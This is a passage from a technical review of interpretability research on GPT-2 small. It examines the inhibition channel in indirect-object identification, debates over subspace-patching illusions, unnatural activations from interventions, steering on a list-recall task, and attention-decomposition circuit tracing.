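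The tests so far measured head 9.9's attention, which can change without changing the model's answer, for example because backup heads can take over the copying. Merullo and colleagues therefore also tested the channel by subspace patching, which replaces an activation's value along chosen directions with its value from another prompt. If the two prompts differ only in the order of the names and the patch makes the model switch to the wrong name, the patched directions seem to carry the order.

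Makelov and colleagues argue that this inference can fail. Their simplest example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden units and one output $y$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only the third unit contributes to the network's output, $y = x$. The first unit is called causally disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it is always 0, though it would affect the output if it were nonzero.

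Now take the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and patch along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

1. The hidden vectors are $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$.
2. Their components along $v$ are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$.
3. Adding that much of $v$ to the second vector gives $(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$.
4. The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$.

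The patch doesn't change the unit that carries the input to the output, yet it works perfectly, as if $v$ carried the input. The disconnected unit differs between the prompts, and the patch uses that difference to set the dormant unit to 2, a value that no input produces. Patching only the disconnected unit or only the dormant unit would not change the output.

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on its output. This leaves room for a misleading direction, and Makelov and colleagues expect one in nearly any MLP layer that sits between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP in layer 8 is one such layer because it comes after the inhibition heads and before the mover heads.

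They searched for such a direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to train a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places.

### The patching results

Makelov and colleagues report two measures. The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) uses the gap between the raw scores of the correct and the repeated name:

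$$\mathrm{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{gap after the patch}}{\text{gap before the patch}}$$

An FLDD of 0% means no change, 100% means the gap has closed, and anything above 100% means the model now gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. A negative value means the patch widened the gap. Interchange accuracy is the share of patched runs in which the model predicts the repeated name. This is a harder test, since the repeated name must have a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary.

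The last row below is the result that Merullo and colleagues report for the inhibition channel. The other rows come from Makelov and colleagues.

| What the patch replaces | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction trained with DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the piece of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
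| Residual stream direction trained with DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the piece of it that the mover heads' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Only the piece of it that the mover heads' queries read | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| Inhibition channel | 97.5% | 35% |

Patching along the trained MLP direction closes almost half of the gap, although patching the whole MLP closes none of it. Most of the effect disappears when the patch leaves out the component of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output. The effect in the toy network also depended on a disconnected direction.

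Makelov and colleagues then repeated the search using an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were the same size as the real MLP's. They left the real MLP running and added only the change that the patch made to the random MLP's output. The direction they found reduced the gap even more than the original direction had, which is strong evidence that the original result depended little on anything the real MLP had learned.

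The inhibition channel does much better than the MLP direction on both measures. The average gap on Makelov and colleagues' test sentences is 3.3. An FLDD of 97.5% would shrink that to about 0.08, leaving the two names nearly tied. Merullo and colleagues compare their result with the whole-MLP patch and the gradient direction, and conclude that these one-dimensional subspaces are a primary mechanism for choosing the name.

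The whole-MLP patch is an easy baseline, though, because that layer isn't supposed to matter. The misleading MLP direction, which the channel clearly beats, would have been a better baseline. Merullo and colleagues describe the gradient direction as directly optimized for the task, but it's the average gradient of the mover heads' attention, computed without training on the model's answers. A stronger comparison, which they don't mention, is the direction that Makelov and colleagues trained on the answers. It flips 74.8% of predictions, compared with 35% for the inhibition channel.

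Still, that trained direction may be too strong a standard. It has a larger effect than replacing the whole residual stream, which contains it, so training for a large effect seems to have found a direction that exaggerates the natural signal. The whole-stream patch, which flips 54.8% of predictions, may be a better estimate of how much the model's own signal can do at that point. The inhibition channel achieves most of that effect.

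The comparison is loose because the researchers patched different places. Makelov and colleagues changed the residual stream at the last token after layer 8, which contains everything that earlier components have written there. Merullo and colleagues patched only the inhibition heads' own subspaces, which left unchanged any position information from other heads or from other parts of the same heads. We would therefore expect their patch to give a lower number even if the channel were entirely genuine.

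### Checks on the residual stream directions

Makelov and colleagues think subspace patching can mislead, but they present their two residual stream directions as successes. Their checks show what evidence is needed to support that claim.

The main check splits each direction according to what the mover heads can read. The three mover heads' query matrices together read from a 192-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. A random direction would have about half its length in that subspace. The trained direction has 91% and the gradient direction 98%. As the table shows, patching only the readable piece preserves most of the effect. The unreadable piece has an FLDD of 13.9% for the trained direction and 2.2% for the gradient direction. (It can have some effect because other heads in later layers may read it.)

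The two directions also have a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. One came from the model's answers and the other from the mover heads' attention, so this similarity would be surprising if the trained direction worked through an unrelated pathway.

The researchers also found that on ordinary IOI prompts, only the inhibition heads, and not the MLP in layer 8, wrote different amounts along the trained direction depending on the order of the names. Patching the misleading MLP direction therefore makes that MLP write something it doesn't normally write.

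They repeated the comparison with 100-dimensional subspaces. The MLP subspace had an FLDD of 62%, but this fell to 17% when they patched its readable and unreadable pieces as separate directions, so that one could no longer drive the other. The same change raised the FLDD of the residual stream subspace from 190% to 200%. Using more dimensions therefore doesn't remove the problem in the MLP or create it in the residual stream.

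It also matters where the patch is applied. Everything that earlier layers pass on at the last token goes through the residual stream, so patching the residual stream there intercepts all of it. A patch to an MLP layer would miss the real signal, which bypasses that layer in this circuit.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the team behind DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept most of the observations but reject the word "illusion", because they see the observations as facts about how networks represent information across many units, which a good method should find.

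Their main argument is that the readable-piece test can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, the third unit is the direction $(0, 0, 1)$. Its readable piece, the projection onto the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. The third unit therefore looks illusory by this test, even though it is the only unit that drives the output.

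The 20% depends on the length of the vector, however. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction using a vector of length 1, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has length 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of exactly 5, so the genuine unit passes. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the arithmetic goes the other way.)

The test isn't useful in the toy network, because the misleading direction passes too. The network has a single output, so only one line in the hidden space is readable, and patching along that line copies the whole output regardless of the starting direction. GPT-2's MLP has 768 output dimensions, so different directions have different readable parts and the test can separate them.

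The reply's more general point seems right. Earlier layers can produce variation in directions that later layers ignore. A real signal can therefore have a large component that later layers don't read, so a weaker effect from the component they do read is a warning sign but not proof. The whole-MLP patch and the random weights are stronger evidence against the MLP direction.

Makelov and colleagues concede a related problem. Rotating the toy network's hidden space can make the misleading direction play exactly the role that the third unit played before. Calling one direction real and another illusory therefore assumes that the original units are meaningful. Makelov and colleagues answer that heads and MLPs in transformers have repeatedly been found to do different jobs, so mixing them together makes for worse explanations.

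Wu and colleagues also object that FLDD can be large when a patch has hardly changed the model's output. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50%, although the model still predicts the same name. They regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything.

The example is less worrying for GPT-2 on this task, where the gap is large. Closing half of a gap of 3.3 lowers the odds from about 27:1 to about 5:1. But the objection does apply to the inhibition channel's 97.5%, which could suggest nearly complete control if read without the 35%.

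### One head is not enough at natural values

Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on the IOI task themselves, training a single direction at each of several places in the model. Interchange accuracy was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in that layer's MLP, close to the earlier results. It was about 11% at the input to layer 8 and about 48% in the combined output of the layer's attention heads. Attention in layer 8 therefore adds most of the position signal, though some is already there from layer 7.

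Wu and colleagues got 0% for any single head in layer 8. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together reached less than 20%, even though leaving either one out of the full set caused the largest drops. In layer 7, the most important heads were 7.9 and 7.3. These four heads are the same inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found, but Wu and colleagues conclude that the position signal is distributed across heads.

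This is compatible with the scaling experiment, in which one direction from head 8.10 was enough to redirect 9.9, because the two experiments differ in two ways. First, DAS replaces a head's value with one from another real sentence, while Merullo and colleagues could make $\alpha$ arbitrarily large. Second, they measured 9.9's attention, while interchange accuracy requires the whole model to change its answer. An inhibition head can have a one-dimensional output to 9.9 and still be only one of several heads sending the same signal. The removal results also suggest that several heads contribute, since no single head's part supplied more than about a fifth of the gap.

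### Unnatural activations

The size of $\alpha$ raises a wider problem, which is that interventions can produce activations unlike those the model produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found this with several common interventions, including DAS. They consider some of these changes harmless, such as a shift that has no effect on later layers, or an unusual value along a direction where only the sign affects later layers.

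But an unnatural activation can also switch on a pathway that is normally silent, and this doesn't require a trained direction. In one of their examples, a small network separates two classes, A and B, and one of its hidden units computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The unit is 0 for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B vectors gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network now answers A, entirely because of a unit that plays no part when it classifies a real A.

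Setting a head's output to a multiple of one vector carries a similar risk. It removes the other 63 parts of the output, and with a large $\alpha$ the result may be far from anything the head normally writes. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how unnatural the activations are and testing whether the effect depends on context. The 200 sentences in two orders partly test this dependence, but only within one task.

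Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how often this happens in practice by planting hidden pathways in language models, including GPT-2 small. The pathways do nothing on the test prompts, so they don't change the model's ordinary answers. Switching them off shows exactly which interventions depended on them.

The researchers trained DAS on the modified GPT-2 for a task about gendered pronouns. For the three kinds of planted pathway that push individual units outside their normal range, at least 90% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. On subject-verb agreement, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share was at most about 7%. A trained direction can therefore easily use the wrong mechanism, but it doesn't always.

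Checking whether the patched activation looked natural also didn't help much. By two common distance measures, successes that relied on a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than genuine successes were on the pronoun task.

Liu and Chen then tested unmodified GPT-2 on IOI. They held the later MLP neurons within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of each patch's effect disappeared. Among successful DAS patches, only 0.3% relied heavily on activity outside those ranges, and none of the successful whole-activation patches did.

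This is reassuring for IOI patching in general, but less so for the inhibition channel. The check covers only MLP neurons at the last position, while the channel works through the attention of later heads. The check also misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. When the researchers planted such pathways in GPT-2, the check caught at most 1.5% of the successes that depended on them.

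### A test that would settle the question

There are two good reasons to doubt that the inhibition channel is an illusion like the one in the MLP. Merullo and colleagues chose its directions from the weights, so no training process could have steered them toward a dormant pathway. Unlike the layer 8 MLP, the inhibition heads also matter as whole components, which Wang and colleagues showed by path patching.

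It also helps that 8.10.1 is rank one. Its vector $v$ has a piece that 9.9's query reads and a piece that the query does not read, and both grow in the same proportion when 8.10.1 writes more of $v$. In the toy network, the unread piece varied while the readable piece stayed at zero. This could happen in head 8.10 only if its other parts cancelled the readable piece on sentence after sentence.

That seems unlikely, but the experiments so far don't rule it out. Removing a part doesn't rule it out, because setting a part to zero is the same as patching in a value of zero. In the toy network with an input of 1, zeroing the misleading direction changes the output from 1 to 0, so removal also makes that direction look important. Keeping only the top parts doesn't rule it out either, because that would also delete anything that normally cancels them.

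A direct test would adapt the main check that Makelov and colleagues used:

1. Split the output direction of 8.10.1 into the piece that 9.9's query matrix reads and the piece that it sends to zero, and rescale each to length 1.
2. Take two sentences that differ only in the order of the names, and patch head 8.10's output along each piece separately, using natural values.
3. Measure 9.9's attention to the two names.
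4. Do the same for the other inhibition heads, one at a time and then together.

If the channel is real, patching the readable piece should redirect 9.9 about as well as patching the full direction does. If other parts of the head normally cancel it, the readable piece will hardly differ between the two sentences, and patching it will do little. The unreadable piece can directly affect 9.9's query only through the rescaling in layer normalization, so it serves as a control.

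Merullo and colleagues don't report this test. The nearest evidence comes from Makelov and colleagues, who found that the inhibition heads naturally write different amounts along the trained direction depending on the order of the names. This makes complete cancellation unlikely for the heads as a whole, but the trained direction is not one of those the SVD picks out. Measuring its cosine similarity with the SVD directions would be a quick first step. Running both patches on the same sentences, in the residual stream after layer 8, would make the 35% and the 74.8% comparable.

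## Recalling the missing item from a list

An IOI sentence has only two candidate names, so the mover head only needs a signal for which of the two to avoid. Merullo and colleagues built the Laundry List task to test what the inhibition channel does with more candidates. The prompt lists N objects, then repeats N−1 of them, and the model has to name the missing one.

### The task and how GPT-2 fails it

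A prompt with three objects could read "The shelf holds a lamp, a book and a cup. Nina packed the cup, the lamp and the". The right answer is "book". The researchers drew the objects from a pool of 22 and made 250 prompts for each number of objects N from 3 to 20.

The second list is shuffled, and its sentence is worded differently from the first. Otherwise an induction head could do much of the task by finding the last object named, looking up what came after it in the first list, and copying that. With the order changed, the model has to identify the objects that appear twice and then copy the remaining one. This is close to what it does in IOI, except that the inhibition heads now have to steer the mover heads away from N−1 repeated items.

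GPT-2 small gets 64% of the prompts right with three objects and about 51% with four, and its accuracy keeps falling as the list grows. Guessing randomly among the listed objects would give 33% and 25%, so the model can do the task to some extent. But its success can depend on the order of the objects, and it is strongly biased toward naming the last item, whether or not that item is missing.

That bias could inflate the overall accuracy. Suppose the missing object is equally likely to be in each position, and the model is always right when the object is last. An overall accuracy of 64% with three objects then requires only 46% accuracy on the other two positions. With four objects, an overall accuracy of 51% requires only 35% on the other three.

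Merullo and colleagues describe unreliable recall from longer lists as a general weakness of transformer language models. But the models they used have only around 100 million parameters, which was already small in 2024, so their results don't show what current models can do.

### What the inhibition heads attend to

When GPT-2 is about to name the last object, its inhibition heads become highly active, meaning that they put a lot of attention on tokens other than the end-of-text marker. Attention heads often attend to that marker when their function isn't needed, so attention to other tokens is a rough sign that a head is in use. The inhibition heads attend to all the repeated objects, as one would expect if they were making the mover head avoid each of them.

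Merullo and colleagues also ran the model on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages, and looked at passages where the inhibition heads were active. These were mostly lists and other text where repetition would be out of place. In a comma-separated list, for example, the heads attend from a comma back to items already named. The researchers conclude that the heads serve the same function in general text as in IOI and the Laundry List task.

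This makes it less likely that the mechanism is a quirk of artificial prompts. It's fairly weak evidence about function, though, because the researchers judged the passages by eye, and a head's attention doesn't show what the head writes. They found qualitatively similar patterns in heads 6.1, 6.7 and 8.3, but with a weaker preference for earlier list items, and 8.3 doesn't behave like an inhibition head in IOI. A stronger test would remove the inhibition parts while the model runs on web text and count how often it repeats a list item.

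### Steering with one direction and with three

In IOI, scaling one direction was enough to make head 9.9 attend to either name. Merullo and colleagues repeated that experiment on the lists, but it no longer worked with more than two objects. Whatever multiple they chose, 9.9 mostly attended to the first or last object. The objects in between seemed to share a single point along that direction.

They then varied three directions at once, the output directions of the top parts of three inhibition heads. They set each direction to 21 different multiples, from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, and tried all 9,261 combinations. For each combination they ran the whole dataset for a given N, about 2.3 million prompts across all combinations, and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most on average. One dataset took about 12 hours on a single graphics card. They note that −100 to 100 may not be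 the best range.

The paper lists the three parts as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10, but the last label is probably a misprint for 8.10.1. The researchers left out head 7.3 because removing its top part had the least effect, which suggests that each of the other three heads supplies one part. If 8.6.10 were right, head 8.10 would be missing too, even though it's the head they used for the one-direction version of this experiment.

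In the resulting map, the first and last objects each have a region of the three-dimensional space, and each added object gets its own wedge between them. With three directions, a researcher can therefore steer head 9.9's attention to the middle of the list, which wasn't possible with one.

The order breaks down as the list grows. At around 9 or 10 objects, the wedges become small and start to break into pieces, and the objects in the middle of the list are squeezed into a small neighborhood. The breakdown has no clean threshold. In the full set of maps, which covers 3 to 10 objects and 20, the researchers note artifacts in the maps for 8 and 10 objects but not in the one for 9.

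### Why one direction reaches only the ends

Merullo and colleagues report the shape of the map without deriving it, and compare the neglected middle to an earlier finding that language models overlook information in the middle of long inputs. But most of the shape follows from the query-composition formula, without assuming that the model has any special trouble with the middle.

Let $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ be the three output directions and $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ the chosen multiples. Leaving out layer normalization and anything that the intervening layers do with the change, head 9.9's attention score for object $j$ is

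$$s_j = b_j + \alpha_1 g_{1j} + \alpha_2 g_{2j} + \alpha_3 g_{3j}, \qquad g_{ij} = \frac{v_i\,\mathrm{QK}\,x_j^T}{8}$$

The constant $b_j$ is the score object $j$ gets from everything else in the residual stream at the last position. The slope $g_{ij}$ measures how strongly the object's key responds to direction $i$. So each object's score is a constant plus a linear function of the setting, and the object with the highest score gets the most attention.

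Now take three objects and a single direction, with slopes of −1, 0 and 1 and all constants equal to 0. The scores are:

| Multiple $\alpha$ | First object | Middle object | Last object |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Of the three objects, the last gets the most attention from head 9.9 when the multiple $\alpha$ is positive, and the first gets the most when $\alpha$ is negative. If the head attends only to these three, the last object gets 87% of its attention at $\alpha = 2$. The middle object's share is largest at $\alpha = 0$, where each object gets a third.

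If the constants are nearly equal, only the objects with the most extreme slopes can win by any real margin, however many objects there are. IOI has only two names, so both have extreme slopes and one direction is enough.

The middle object can win on a line if its constant is higher than the average of the other two constants. With a constant of 0.5, it wins for multiples between −0.5 and 0.5. This would be a small window around zero, where the steering barely changes head 9.9's existing preference.

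With a second direction, the middle object can get the most attention. Suppose the same three objects have slopes of 1, 0 and 1 along it. Setting the first multiple to 0 and the second to −2 gives scores of −2, 0 and −2, so the middle object gets 79% of the attention. The negative multiple lowers the scores of only the two objects with nonzero slopes along the second direction.

We can plot each object as a point whose coordinates are its slopes, one for each direction. If the constants are equal, an object can win outright only if its point is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. With one direction, that shape is a line segment, so at most two objects can win outright. With two or three directions, any number of points can be corners, for instance if they lie on a circle.

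The wedges follow from the same formula. The difference between two objects' scores is linear in the setting, so if an object wins at two settings, it also wins at every setting on the straight line between them, which makes its region convex. If the constants are equal, doubling all three multiples doubles every lead without changing the winner, so each region is a wedge that spreads out from the origin.

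### Why the regions shrink and break up

More objects have to share the same space, so the regions get smaller on average. How much this matters depends on how the objects' slopes are arranged. Take N points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and choose a setting of length $R$ that points straight at one of them. That object leads each of its two neighbors by

$$R\left(1 - \cos\frac{360^\circ}{N}\right)$$

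The lead is $R$ with four objects, 0.29 $R$ with eight, 0.19 $R$ with ten, and 0.05 $R$ with twenty. Doubling a long list cuts the lead to roughly a quarter, so a researcher has to make the channel's signal about four times as strong to get the same attention.

Eight points at the corners of a cube have a lead of 0.67 $R$, more than twice the lead of eight points on a circle, so a three-dimensional channel can in principle index eight objects comfortably. If GPT-2's map is already near its limit at about eight, the cause is probably how its keys arrange the objects. The middle objects seem to end up close together on the maps. If they do, they would have similar slopes, and no setting could separate them well.

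The breaking up is harder to explain. In the linear formula, a region is always in one piece, however small it gets, so the fractures must come from something that the formula leaves out. There are at least three candidates:

- The maps sample the space in steps of 10. A wedge thinner than that can look like scattered dots even if it is whole.
- Each dot shows an average over many prompts. The constants and slopes differ from prompt to prompt, and the object with the highest average attention needn't have a convex region even if every single prompt gives it one.
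- The output of head 7.9 passes through the rest of layers 7 and 8 before 9.9 reads it, and the MLPs there can respond to large multiples in nonlinear ways.

The first two would come from how the researchers drew the map, and only the third involves the model itself breaking down. Running a finer grid over a small part of the space, one prompt at a time, would help tell them apart. Until then, the shrinking regions seem like better evidence of limited capacity than the fractures are.

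### How far steering repairs the task

To test whether moving 9.9's attention also improves the model's answers, Merullo and colleagues set the three parts to a region of the space chosen by the correct object's position in the first list, and measured accuracy. It rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, and to about 51% with eight, the level the unaltered model reaches with four. Generally, the steered model did about as well on N objects as the unaltered one did on N/2, though the gains shrank on the longest lists.

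These are large effects for three numbers. They show that the channel affects the final answer as well as head 9.9's attention. They also show that the same few directions work for both objects and names.

But the researchers picked the setting by looking up the position of the correct answer, so nobody could use this as a fix without already knowing the answer. The 86% should also be compared with 100%, the accuracy we would expect if the channel fully controlled the model's choice. Even with the channel pointed at the right object, one prompt in seven fails with three objects, and about half fail with eight.

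Some of these failures may come from heads other than 9.9, which also copy objects into the prediction and can promote more wrong answers when a prompt contains more objects. Some may also come from using one area of the space for every prompt with the same answer position, because that area was right on average but not necessarily for each prompt. Checking whether 9.9 attended to the right object in the prompts that failed would separate these cases.

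Another concern is that the researchers don't mention choosing the areas on one set of prompts and measuring accuracy on another. If the answers are spread evenly over the positions, there are only about 31 prompts per position with eight objects, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Trying thousands of settings on those prompts and keeping the best would probably overstate the gain considerably.

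With three objects there are about 83 prompts per position, and the standard error at 86% is under 4 points. A gain of 22 points is then hard to put down to lucky choices alone. Choosing a whole area instead of the single best setting should also limit the problem, particularly if the choice came from the map of 9.9's attention and not from accuracy. The result for three objects therefore looks safer than the one for eight. (New prompts would be a limited check in any case, if they drew on the same 22 objects. With 20 objects per list there are only 231 possible selections, so the prompts differ mainly in order.)

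Repeating the search over three directions from other heads, such as the high-scoring parts of 6.1, 6.7 and 8.3, would also help show how much of the gain is specific to this channel and how much could come from any change to 9.9's query chosen to suit each answer.

In the body of the paper, the gains on the Laundry List task come from setting the model's activations, but the abstract attributes them to changes in its weights as well. The weight edits in the body involve IOI sentences and, in a separate experiment, training checkpoints of another model. The abstract's sentence about the gains is the same in the conference version and the March 2025 revision.

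A fixed weight edit couldn't do what the steering does, because the setting has to change with the answer and the weights are the same for every prompt. The 86% and 51% are therefore evidence only about steering. An edit that strengthened the whole channel could still help, but testing that would take a different experiment.

### Is the channel full?

Merullo and colleagues attribute the model's failures to limited capacity. They think that when many objects crowd into a small space, each object's region shrinks and fragments, so the model can't pick out the right one. They add that the model doesn't seem able to move through the space well enough on its own, even though it has learned to represent positions there. The first problem is that the mover head can't distinguish the settings. The second is that the inhibition heads send the wrong setting, even though the mover head can distinguish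 them.

Crowding can't explain much of the unaltered model's failure on short lists, which points to the second problem. With three objects, the regions are large and tidy, but the model still fails on 36% of prompts, and a better setting fixes more than half of those failures. Adding a fourth object lowers the unaltered model's accuracy by another 13 points, although the map only starts to break up with much longer lists.

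This explanation better accounts for the fall in steered accuracy, from 86% with three objects to about 51% with eight. The researchers supply the setting when they steer the model, so the inhibition heads can't be causing the fall. It must depend on how well head 9.9 can read the setting and how much the rest of the model follows that head.

One reason the inhibition heads might send a poor setting is that a head has to average over everything it attends to. Let $c_k$ be the amount that a head would write along its output direction if it attended only to the repeated object $k$. If object $m$ is missing and the head spreads its attention evenly over the other N−1, it writes

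$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq m} c_k = \frac{C - c_m}{N-1}$$

where $C$ is the sum of all N amounts. The only part of this that depends on which object is missing is $c_m$, and it is divided by N−1. In IOI, where N is 2, the head sends it at full strength. With three objects the signal is half as strong, and with eight it is a seventh. So the message would fade as the list grew, even if the mover head's regions stayed exactly the same size.

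This argument comes from the formula, not a measurement, and real attention won't be perfectly even. But it fits the attention the researchers saw on all the repeated objects, and it would explain why writing a strong setting by hand helps so much. It might also account for the bias toward the last item. When the signal is weak, the constants $b_j$ determine where 9.9 attends, and the model falls back on its default behavior. The geometry alone would favor the first and last objects equally, since both are at the ends, so something else must cause the bias toward the last.

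The inhibition heads may also receive bad input. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, examined inhibition heads on the Colored Objects task, where the answer is a color mentioned earlier in the prompt. The heads slightly hurt the model's performance on this task. Replacing their contribution to the mover heads' queries with activations from another prompt widened the gap between the right and wrong answers by around 1% to 3%, when one would expect it to narrow the gap.

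In that task the colors don't repeat, so the heads lack the duplicate signal that guides them in IOI. The researchers suggested that these heads would help if they received the right signal. The channel therefore fails because its input is bad, not because it lacks space. The Laundry List task does have duplicates, so the fault can't be quite the same. But the duplicate-token heads have to mark N−1 objects instead of one, and if they miss some, the inhibition heads will pass on an incomplete signal.

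Recording what the inhibition heads naturally write along the three directions would help a lot to distinguish these explanations. For each failed prompt, one could check whether the natural setting falls in the region of the correct object. If it usually does, the failure arises in the mover head or later. Otherwise, it arises in the inhibition heads or their inputs, and if the settings for different answers also draw closer together in proportion to 1/(N−1), averaging is the likely reason.

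Averaging also suggests a repair that wouldn't require knowing the answer. One could take the three parts' natural outputs, subtract their average over many prompts so that the constant portion doesn't grow too, and multiply the remainder by a fixed factor. If accuracy on longer lists improved, the right message must have been present but too weak. Otherwise, the steering gains would come more from the researchers' knowledge of the answer than from what the inhibition heads computed.

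## Tracing the signal from the mover head's side, prompt by prompt

Merullo and colleagues took the channel's directions from the inhibition heads' weights and then set the values by hand. Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella start from the mover head instead in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They run the model normally on a single prompt and work out which directions and which earlier heads produced the mover head's attention score for the correct name. They finished the paper before learning of Merullo and colleagues' work.

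### Writing one score as 64 terms

Franco and Crovella apply the SVD to the later head's QK matrix, which gives the parts $t_k a_k^T b_k$ from the discussion of the composition score. Putting these into the attention formula gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{63} t_k\,(x_i \cdot a_k)\,(x_j \cdot b_k)$$

Each term multiplies a singular value by the component of the attending position's stream vector along the query-side direction $a_k$ and by the component of the attended token's stream vector along the matching key-side direction $b_k$. A term is zero if either component is zero. The directions are the same for every prompt, but the terms vary with the stream vectors.

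When a head attends strongly to a token, a few terms are typically large and positive, while the others have mixed signs and mostly cancel. This pattern is called sparse attention decomposition. The large terms are often not the ones with the largest singular values $t_k$, so the sparsity doesn't come from a few dominant singular values.

Franco and Crovella decide which terms count by discarding the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. Suppose a head had only six terms: 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The four smallest add up to −1, and adding the 5 would bring the sum to 4, so they would keep the 9 and the 5. In GPT-2 small, they usually keep fewer than 20 of the 64 terms.

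For head 9.9, many of the same directions recur from prompt to prompt. Franco and Crovella took the 12 that appeared most consistently and measured how much of each token's stream vector lay in the 12-dimensional key-side subspace. This amount cleanly separated names from other words. Some of what 9.9 matches therefore only indicates that a token is a name, which can't distinguish "John" from "Mary".

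### From directions to senders

The next step is to find out who wrote along the kept directions. If an earlier head adds $o$ at the last position, its contribution through that position is

$$c = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{t_k}\;(o \cdot a_k)$$

where $S$ is the set of kept terms. The square root divides the singular value equally between the query side and the key side. Franco and Crovella choose the sign of each $a_k$ so that the stream vector at the attending position has a positive component along it, so a positive contribution means that the earlier head pushed the query further in the direction it already had.

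They calculated this for the mover heads 9.9 and 10.0, first with all 64 directions and then with only the kept ones. With all 64, many heads had high contributions, and the known inhibition heads didn't stand out. With the kept directions, 8.6 stood out for both mover heads, as did 7.3 and 7.9 for 9.9.

The filter probably matters so much because the formula includes what the earlier head writes on the query side but leaves out what the attended token has on the key side. Without the filter, a large write along some $a_k$ counts in full even if "Mary" has nothing along the matching $b_k$. The filter discards most of these directions because their terms are small or negative.

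Head 8.10 doesn't stand out for either mover head, although Merullo and colleagues used it for their scaling experiment and Wu and colleagues found it to be one of the two most important heads in layer 8. Head 7.3 stands out for 9.9, even though removing its top part hardly changed where 9.9 attends. The methods agree about 8.6 and 7.9 but disagree about how much 8.10 and 7.3 each contribute. One possible cause is that the contribution formula describes the raw score of "Mary", whereas the other experiments measured 9.9's attention or the model's answer.

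### Tracing backward and checking the connections

Franco and Crovella traced 256 IOI prompts covering both name orders, 15 templates and 106 names. They started at the three mover heads and traced a head only when it gave more than half of its attention to a single token other than the first token. At each step they kept the smallest group of earlier heads that supplied at least 70% of the contributions, then repeated the procedure for those heads. They traced both the attending and the attended position.

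The most frequent connections, those that appeared more than 170 times, involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit that a trace from the mover heads could reach. The other ten aren't necessarily mistakes. Head 2.8, for instance, attends to the verb and feeds into 8.6, and removing its signals affects the model's performance.

To test a connection, the researchers projected the earlier head's output onto the kept directions, then either subtracted that projection or added a second copy of it. They made the change either in the earlier head's output, where every later component could read it, or only in the later head's input. As a control, they repeated this with the same number of directions chosen at random from those the rule had discarded for that head.

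For almost all the connections tested, removing the signal narrowed the gap between the scores of the correct name and the repeated name, and boosting it widened the gap. Both interventions modify the head's actual output, so they avoid the arbitrarily large values of the scaling experiment.

The stream vector also changed very little. When the researchers changed only the later head's input, the vector's cosine similarity with the original was generally above 0.999, and its length typically changed by less than 1%. This makes a very unnatural activation unlikely, but a cosine of 0.999 still allows a perpendicular change of about 4.5% of the vector's length. Liu and Chen also used planted pathways to show that an activation can look natural and still work through the wrong mechanism.

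Mover head 9.6 was an exception. Removing the signals at its input lowered its attention to the correct name, as expected, but strengthened the model's preference for that name. The more 9.6's attention score fell, the more the preference grew. Removing the same signals from the earlier heads' outputs had the usual harmful effect. Franco and Crovella suggest that 9.6 has a different role from the other two mover heads, but leave the question open. Correctly explaining why a head attends to a token also doesn't establish that the attention helps the model.

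### A linear stand-in for softmax

The 2024 method explains the raw score of one token, so a head that raised the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally would look important in the trace without helping the mover head choose between them.

Franco and Crovella (2025) address this in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* by setting a stricter problem. Their poster for the paper, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the problem as finding the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components hadn't written to that subspace. They call the signals that meet this condition attention-causal communication (ACC).

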